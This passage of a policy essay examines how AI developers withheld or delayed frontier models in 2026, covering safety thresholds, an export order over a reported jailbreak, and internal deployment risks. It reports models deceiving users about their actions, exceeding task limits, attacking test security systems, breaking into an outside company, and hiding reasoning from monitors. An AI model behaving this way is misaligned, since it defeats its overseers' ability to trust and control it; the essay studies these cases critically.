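Anthropic did nothing inconsistent, since a policy sets a minimum and a company can always be more careful. But a critic could say that the policy failed, because it had no bearing on the most important release decision Anthropic had yet made. A company that restricts a model on its own judgement can also lift the restriction the same way, and in April nobody outside Anthropic could say how good the safeguards would have to be before it did so.

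When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, the policy does require it to publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this when the policy required it. If so, Anthropic did not meet the policy's reporting requirement, even though its handling of the release went beyond what the policy required.

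Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and well before anyone else had access. The company first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had never arranged such a review before.

General customers waited about two months, until Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms in June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. If someone asked Fable 5 a blocked question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Better safeguards thus allowed Anthropic to release the model's general abilities while still restricting its hacking abilities. This arrangement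 depended on Fable 5's safeguards, since a jailbreak could give any customer some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government apparently believed that someone had found such a jailbreak. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, which required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model.

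Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, without trying to separate customers by nationality. It did so only because of a government order, which it disputed. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says the government credited the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon.

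Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws. It found that other public models could discover the same flaws without any jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other public models, which are a moving baseline, and the demonstration showed almost no uplift over them. This is a good argument about the flaws used in the demonstration but a weaker one about the jailbreak, because a technique tried on easy flaws might also work on serious ones. The government may have had that in mind, but it published no reasoning, so outsiders have only Anthropic's side of the technical dispute.

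Anthropic also warned that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would follow if the standard prohibited any jailbreak, since Anthropic suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. It is unclear whether officials meant to apply such a strict standard.

The government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order, though only vetted American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Neither side described any technical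 change. The model may have become harder to jailbreak in those 19 days, or officials may have become more comfortable with it.

The order may have been partly political, since Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, after the Defense Secretary labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners that officials had approved, which is some evidence against a political motive. OpenAI complied, but said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Neither company's safety framework seems to have played any part in these two restrictions.

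### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best test of a written threshold, because the company named the threshold publicly before it released the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts.

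OpenAI introduced stricter controls for work on Astra, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and paused any internal activity that didn't yet meet them. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

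By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical outright. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the second version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

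Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that could run commands on a person's computer once the browser opened a single web file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's response was milder. It said on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, but that smaller-scale training and work that met the new requirements continued.

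The rule about Critical models didn't cause all of these pauses, either. The best-known one followed the break-in at Hugging Face and stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in, though the pause covered some of Astra's training. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra.

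OpenAI can argue that it did not break its own rule. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and by the time it gave Astra that label on 1 September, it had already specified the safeguards. It can also say that it set out stricter controls on the day it raised the alarm, and that the work that continued therefore already met a suitable standard.

A stricter reading would apply the rule-out standard that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI would then have stopped all development on 7 August and resumed only after writing down what a Critical model requires, because the controls it was still putting in place that week were not a finished standard.

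The rule's wording allows either reading, but the second is closer to what most people would take "halt" to mean. OpenAI decided both when the rule applied and what would satisfy it, and the rule never required it to stop completely. The threshold still made a difference, because it gave the staff who were worried about Astra's test results a definite standard to cite. Within a day of their conclusion, the company had paused some of its work and told the public why.

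OpenAI began a restricted release of Astra on 3 September. According to the company, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) described the first group as a handful of partners. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but OpenAI still has to rely on classifiers and account monitoring to stop people who keep trying.

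Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the restrictions would hinder some legitimate work on defence. Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning and Astra's release, but OpenAI had not announced a launch date in August, so outsiders can't tell how much earlier it would otherwise have released the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* expressed doubt that the framework would hold under commercial pressure. The delay was at most a few weeks, which is too short to tell whether it would.

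### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task. Vetting customers would not have solved this, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the customer is honest.

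The High and Critical levels didn't help with this decision because they describe what a model can do, and two models with the same abilities can behave very differently. Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. A good result for one version is evidently a poor guide to how the next will behave, so a company has to check the conduct of each new model even when its abilities have barely changed.

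Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a more doubtful case. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted who could use it. A limited launch alone isn't evidence that a model came near a threshold, because companies also restrict new models when they are short of computing power or want to fix faults with a few customers first. This one would count only if Google tied the restriction to one of its Critical Capability Levels. Whatever the reason, Google didn't slow down for long, rolling out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

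### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about how to slow the development of AI. In it, he disclosed three delays, which affected different models for different reasons, but most of the press coverage concerned a six-week delay at Anthropic.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches and would last until the classifiers improved, but Amodei gave no date.

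Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model. It limited how its employees could use the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

In the third delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted this delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

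Johnson conflated these, reporting that Anthropic had delayed a model's public release and now had six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described the delay in training as a pause in release. A reader of either article might expect a finished model to go on sale in January, but Anthropic planned only to start training one then. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* distinguished the three.

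Only the first delay was clearly meant to keep models from the public because people might misuse them. The second seems to be mainly about what a model might do inside the company, given the mention of monitoring and controls. The third delay applies to a model that doesn't exist yet.

In the first delay, Anthropic paused releases because its safeguards were inadequate, even though it had dropped its written commitment to do so nine months earlier. Its leaders apparently still believed in the old rule, at least on this occasion.

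Amodei's account of the pause doesn't give a figure for the standard the classifiers missed, such as the share of attacks they should block. Outsiders therefore can't check how far short the classifiers fell, or whether they meet the standard once Anthropic decides they are good enough. It is also hard to tell how much the pause held back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

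Some signs suggest the company was spending real resources on the problem. According to Nolan, it had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on its successors.

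### Is withholding a form of marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the product is very powerful. Sceptics have said for years that this is the real purpose of such warnings. Their favourite example is GPT-2, because OpenAI's researchers found no great harm from its full release. Market Realist took a similar view of Fable 5, saying Anthropic had long hyped it as its strongest model.

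Restricted access can bring commercial advantages too. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies an early and exclusive reason to work with Anthropic. Running an expensive model for 200 organisations also costs less than running it for millions of people.

The events of 30 November gave sceptics more grounds for doubt. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had also recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

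The rise in the share price is weaker evidence than it looks. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but investors may have been buying because of the rumours rather than the delays. Even if the essay raised the price, that wouldn't show Amodei wrote it to do so.

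Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and wins recruits and customers because of it, which pressures its rivals to copy it. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know that they chose Anthropic because of such practices. In this account, good publicity is part of how caution is supposed to spread, so Anthropic's care isn't necessarily fake just because the company benefits from looking careful. But Anthropic does have an incentive to look careful whether or not it is.

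The better question is whether the models were dangerous, and the evidence for that is much stronger for Mythos and Astra than for GPT-2. OpenAI was guessing about what people might do with GPT-2's fluent text, whereas Mythos and Astra found real flaws in widely used software and turned them into working attacks. The flaws that Mozilla reportedly fixed in Firefox, for example, existed regardless of Anthropic's motives. They don't show how many criminals would have used the model or how much damage they would have done, but they do suggest the danger was real.

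Some of the decisions also make poor advertisements. Businesses want models that can act on their computers without constant supervision, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it couldn't be trusted to do this within its limits. When the government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was trivial, which is the opposite of what a company would say to make its model seem frighteningly powerful. The shutdown was also costly for Anthropic. OpenAI says that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures and has an interest in saying so.

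The marketing explanation is therefore unconvincing for Mythos and Astra, where the companies described specific attacks the models had carried out. It is harder to dismiss for Anthropic's November pause. That pause may well have been justified, but Amodei asked readers to take his word that the classifiers had fallen short, without naming the affected models or publishing the results. Anthropic could address this doubt by releasing the classifiers' failure rates and the standard it wants them to meet.

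### The cases compared

| Case | What the developer held back | Main concern | Did a written threshold drive it? | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | General release | Help with biological weapons | Yes, the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards | Briefly | Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release; Glasswing partners had access | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | No, by Anthropic's own account | About two months | Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor that blocks cyber tasks; partners got Mythos 5 |
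| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | All access | A reported jailbreak | No, the US Commerce Department ordered it | 12 June to 1 July | The department lifted its controls after Anthropic made pledges about security |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some development work and the release, then advanced cyber functions | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Largely, the Critical cyber level, though OpenAI did not halt all development | 7 August to 3 September; longer for the cyber functions | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient |
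| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release | Dishonesty and exceeding its instructions | No | From 28 September | OpenAI shelved the model |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Wide access at launch | Unclear | Unclear | From 30 September | Unclear |
| New frontier models at Anthropic, November 2026 | General release | Classifiers too weak to catch misuse | No capability threshold; an unpublished standard for classifiers | No end date | Anthropic will resume when the classifiers improve |
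| One frontier model at Anthropic, November 2026 | Full use by employees | Testing, monitoring and controls not yet complete | None cited | No end date | Not stated |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start of pretraining | Theft of the weights, and alignment | No capability threshold; a higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic will start if it is satisfied with its progress |

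## Does withholding help if rivals release and the lab keeps using the model?

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was withholding Mythos from the public. By August, OpenAI had a model that could also find and exploit unknown software flaws. If a rival soon offers the same ability, withholding a model only delays the danger, though the delay may still be worthwhile.

Withholding can still be the better choice if a rival releases a similar model, because the rival's model supplies the benefit as well as the risk. Suppose again that release is worth $2 billion to society and carries a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that both the benefit and the risk build up evenly over two years. If nobody else ever released such a model, withholding it would have a net value of $8 billion. If a rival releases an equally useful and dangerous model after three months, withholding avoids $1.25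 billion of expected harm and costs $0.25 billion in benefits, for a net value of $1 billion. That is an eighth of the value without a rival, but the break-even chance of catastrophe is still 0.2%.

Withholding is worth more than this if defenders use the three months to reduce the later danger. But the company loses customers to its rival, and society may also lose if the rival is less careful and gains influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic relies heavily on this last point.

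### How long the delay lasts

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimated in November that the top American labs are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, and that Chinese models usually trail them by six to 12 months at most. He has an interest in stressing how much a delay hurts his company, but the known cases fit his estimate. Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 and kept it back for more safety testing, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. OpenAI first warned about Astra four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

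Withholding a model for a few months can use up much of a company's lead. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

The Chinese figure is also a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag, since anyone can download many of the strongest Chinese models. Vetting customers does little good once such a model has the dangerous ability. The lag may be shorter than six months in biology, where RAND's Steph Guerra found open-weight models roughly as capable as the leading closed ones.

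Software maintainers can fix many flaws in a few months. Landolt and colleagues used an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption for waiting times, then of the flaws found on the first day, defenders will have fixed just under half after six weeks, about 76% after three months and 94% after six months. The real figures would be lower, since defenders don't find every flaw on the first day and some equipment almost never gets updates.

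Three months is much less useful against biological weapons, because RAND expects some defences to take years to build. The developer can still use the time to improve its classifiers, so that the first model to offer the ability to everyone has strong safeguards. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. No company has a lead that long, so a company that slows down alone can't gain that much time.

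### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to the danger that already exists. OpenAI allows for this in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that area of ability. It may do so only if it meets three conditions:

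- It assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

A rival's release doesn't affect whether a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology, because OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. But it can affect how much OpenAI has to do once a model reaches that threshold.

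A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if attackers can get the same help from a poorly protected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model might inconvenience many biologists while stopping hardly any attacks.

If every company measures its risk against its rivals, standards can fall a long way without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose five developers all have safeguards that stop 99% of attackers. One of them then launches a model whose safeguards stop only 80%. The other four decide that most of the danger already exists and lower their own safeguards to about that level. The next year, one company launches a model whose safeguards stop 60%, and the others follow again. Each company can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk.

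OpenAI's third condition prevents it from being the first to weaken its safeguards, or from making them weaker than those of the developer it is responding to. It still allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level, since safeguards that stop 81% of attackers are more protective than ones that stop 80%. If the rival has published its weights, users can remove the safeguards entirely, so almost anything OpenAI does would be more protective. Publicly acknowledging the change helps outsiders object to it but doesn't limit how large it can be.

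The first condition could be much stricter, depending on whether the same attackers get past both companies' safeguards. Suppose every attacker tries both models. The rival's safeguards stop 80% of attackers, OpenAI's stop 99%, and beating one doesn't make beating the other more likely. About 21% of attackers then get help from at least one model. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped only 81%, this would rise to 35%, a meaningful increase by most standards. But if everyone who can beat OpenAI's weaker safeguards can also beat the rival's, the share stays at 20%.

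To apply the condition properly, OpenAI would therefore have to measure how much the two groups of attackers overlap. The clause doesn't require this measurement and gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI could assume in good faith that the overlap is large and lower its safeguards as its rival did.

OpenAI may also be able to avoid the conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other evidence, "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and the safeguards on them. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to this step. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards because rivals' safeguards are weak, without formally lowering the requirements or telling the public. OpenAI could prevent this in the rewrite it announced in August by applying the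 conditions wherever it considers rivals' models.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reaffirmed the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The policy had always contained an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how it grew. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

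Version 3, from 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic still promises to maintain some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now presents stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, as recommendations for the whole industry.

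Like OpenAI, Anthropic can take marginal risk into account. If it relies partly on marginal risk when deciding to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must approve the risk report. Comparison with rivals can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them, because the company also promises a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at comparable cost.

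Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay, Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that the company may lose the ability to show that a model's risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. He calls this gap the "grey zone". Nine months after Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would mostly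 seem to be raising a false alarm, and its warning might carry less weight later.

He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the most dangerous abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Some of the old requirements, such as protecting weights against state-backed theft, seemed impossible to meet in time without a pause that might last years. In his experience, the policy worked best when its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, it pushed many teams at Anthropic to work together on making models resistant to jailbreaks, and he doubts they would have done this as well without it.

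Karnofsky denies that Anthropic is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where two rivals would both be better off if both held back, but each gains by not doing so. He says that some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. That doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side also gains when the other holds back. Karnofsky needs the stronger claim that these companies would rather race than accept a pause that bound everyone. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't fit well with Anthropic's official case for the change, which Williams and Freund describe in terms of a collective action problem.

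In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise, but he objects that people had relied on it. He thinks breaking it makes later trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between labs and governments. He also argues that the new position goes well beyond the old exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards only in response to another developer, and on the grounds that its own release would add little risk. Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

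Some evidence suggests that people relied on the promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees called the policy an explicit commitment and said to hold the company to it. TIME also reported that Anthropic had pledged not to release models above certain levels until it had robust safety measures. Few people who heard this would have known about the exception.

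Karnofsky makes a good case that the old promise was a bad one, but having made it still does harm. This is particularly awkward for Anthropic because it now wants the industry to slow down together, and each company will do so only if it believes the others' promises. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, came to support the change on balance because they think honesty is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting risk reports like Anthropic's.

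Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the old one. Anthropic's November pauses, which came after it dropped the rule, support his view that a company can be careful without a binding promise. But they don't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

### When one mistaken release is enough

The replacement argument begins with the thought that somebody else will release the model anyway. The same thought can be a reason for more caution. Suppose that five companies have similar models, all too dangerous to release, and that each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. The chance that at least one releases is

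1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If ten companies independently judge whether a model is safe to release, and each is right nine times out of ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one will wrongly release a dangerous ability to the public. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. GPT-2 was a mild example, since one group published its copy of the model even though a student had withheld his.

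The 41% figure applies if the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one releases will be closer to 10%.

A company that is alone in wanting to release should ask whether it has made a mistake, because rivals with comparable models may have seen a danger that it missed. Companies could also decide together. If release required at least three of the five to judge the model safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall below 1%. Giving every company a veto would prevent almost all mistaken releases, but if each company also had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, vetoes would block 41% of safe models. Amodei has warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

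Withholding can still help, based on the same figures. If one of the five companies correctly holds its model back, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four releases, so the dangerous ability stays out of public hands about two times in three. These odds get worse as more companies catch up and each has to decide again. If one of them publishes its model's weights, nobody can undo the release.

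### Models that never leave the company

A company that withholds a model usually keeps using it. Mills (2026) describes the debate about this inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article published on 24 November 2026 and based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees reportedly no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. They have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think researchers can solve the problem, but others aren't convinced.

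The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees. They worry mainly about controlling the models rather than about misuse. They say the strongest models have become hard to contain in tests and sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Withholding such a model from customers does little to solve these problems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, was unreleased. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

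People can also misuse an internal model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters and monitoring that surround a public version. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's precautions for Astra included encrypting the weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since moved the training of sensitive models to isolated clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

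These measures may still fail against the most capable governments. According to a RAND report that Karnofsky cites, the highest of its security levels is currently impossible to achieve. Karnofsky also worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights led it to neglect more ordinary security work. Withholding therefore works best against amateurs, who can't steal a model, and worst against states, which might steal one and gain an ability that most defenders lack.

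Employees are another possible source of misuse. Keeping a model internal reduces the number of users from millions to perhaps a few thousand, and the company knows who they are. But if one employee in 10,000 would misuse the model, a company with 3,000 employees has about a 26% chance of employing at least one such person. Some employees also work with versions that rarely refuse requests, because safety tests require such versions.

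OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse of a High model only for external deployment, but its approach to a Critical model must also be robust to malicious insiders. Karnofsky says that some people at Anthropic thought the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time the company had.

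Even if nobody steals or misuses the model, withholding it means only a few firms have a powerful ability. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A company could also use a private model to develop products, find flaws in other organisations' software or speed up work on its next model. If it stopped releasing its best models, its advantage could grow while outsiders knew less and less about what the company could do.

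According to Mills, some people nonetheless see a solution in companies keeping their strongest models and letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This would make misuse by customers harder, but the public would have to trust the companies' executives with abilities that few others could match or inspect. Anthropic's risk reports help somewhat, because they cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. However, Anthropic itself decides which models meet that standard, and independent reviewers examine the reports only in narrow circumstances.

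### Does restraint spread?

Amodei responds to the problem of competition by arguing that restraint can spread through his "Race to the Top", which he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as making safety something AI companies compete on.

There is some evidence that rivals may follow one lab's safety commitments. After Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work there. Altman said soon after the promise that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

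These practices are fairly easy to copy, at least in form. A company can publish a framework without delaying a model, and can invite evaluators in without showing them everything. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the labs haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also argues that by racing to build the most advanced AI, Anthropic encourages others to race too.

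There is less evidence that restraint spreads when it puts a lab at a disadvantage. Anthropic withheld the first Claude in 2022 partly to avoid triggering a race, but ChatGPT set one off about three months later. Amodei told TIME he suspected it was the right decision, "but it's not totally clear-cut". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites a precedent from aviation, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max.

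OpenAI held back in 2026, but Anthropic's example may not be the reason. OpenAI paused some training in August, after its own model had broken into Hugging Face and before Amodei's September essay. Its release of Astra's cyber abilities to vetted defenders resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both companies may have independently chosen an obvious response to the same danger.

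Rivals also have to believe that the restraint is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so outsiders can't confirm the six-week delay. The blog accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and rivals can't easily tell how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. Embedded evaluators could check this if they had enough access, which would make the example more persuasive.

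Amodei doesn't think setting an example is enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the rules to be mandatory because, he warns, a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

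## Who should set the threshold?

The kind of law Amodei wants would have to specify who sets the threshold. Each company currently sets its own threshold, judges whether its model has crossed it, and decides what to do next. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that address parts of this process, but none specifies how large a chance of catastrophe a developer may accept.

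### Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments. Under these commitments, the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has the formal power to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

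The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. It argues that the nonprofit is therefore accountable for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's employees decided how to test the model, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume training after a partial fix.

But a committee can only judge what staff tell it, and the company can reorganise those staff. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which had worked on the dangers the Preparedness Framework covers.

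Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under Version 3, the board and the trust also have a formal say when Anthropic relies on marginal risk.

In both companies, the executives who judge the risk also gain from a release. This matters even if they are honest. In the earlier example, a company that counted only its own gains and losses would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, even though the break-even chance for society was 0.2%. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not.

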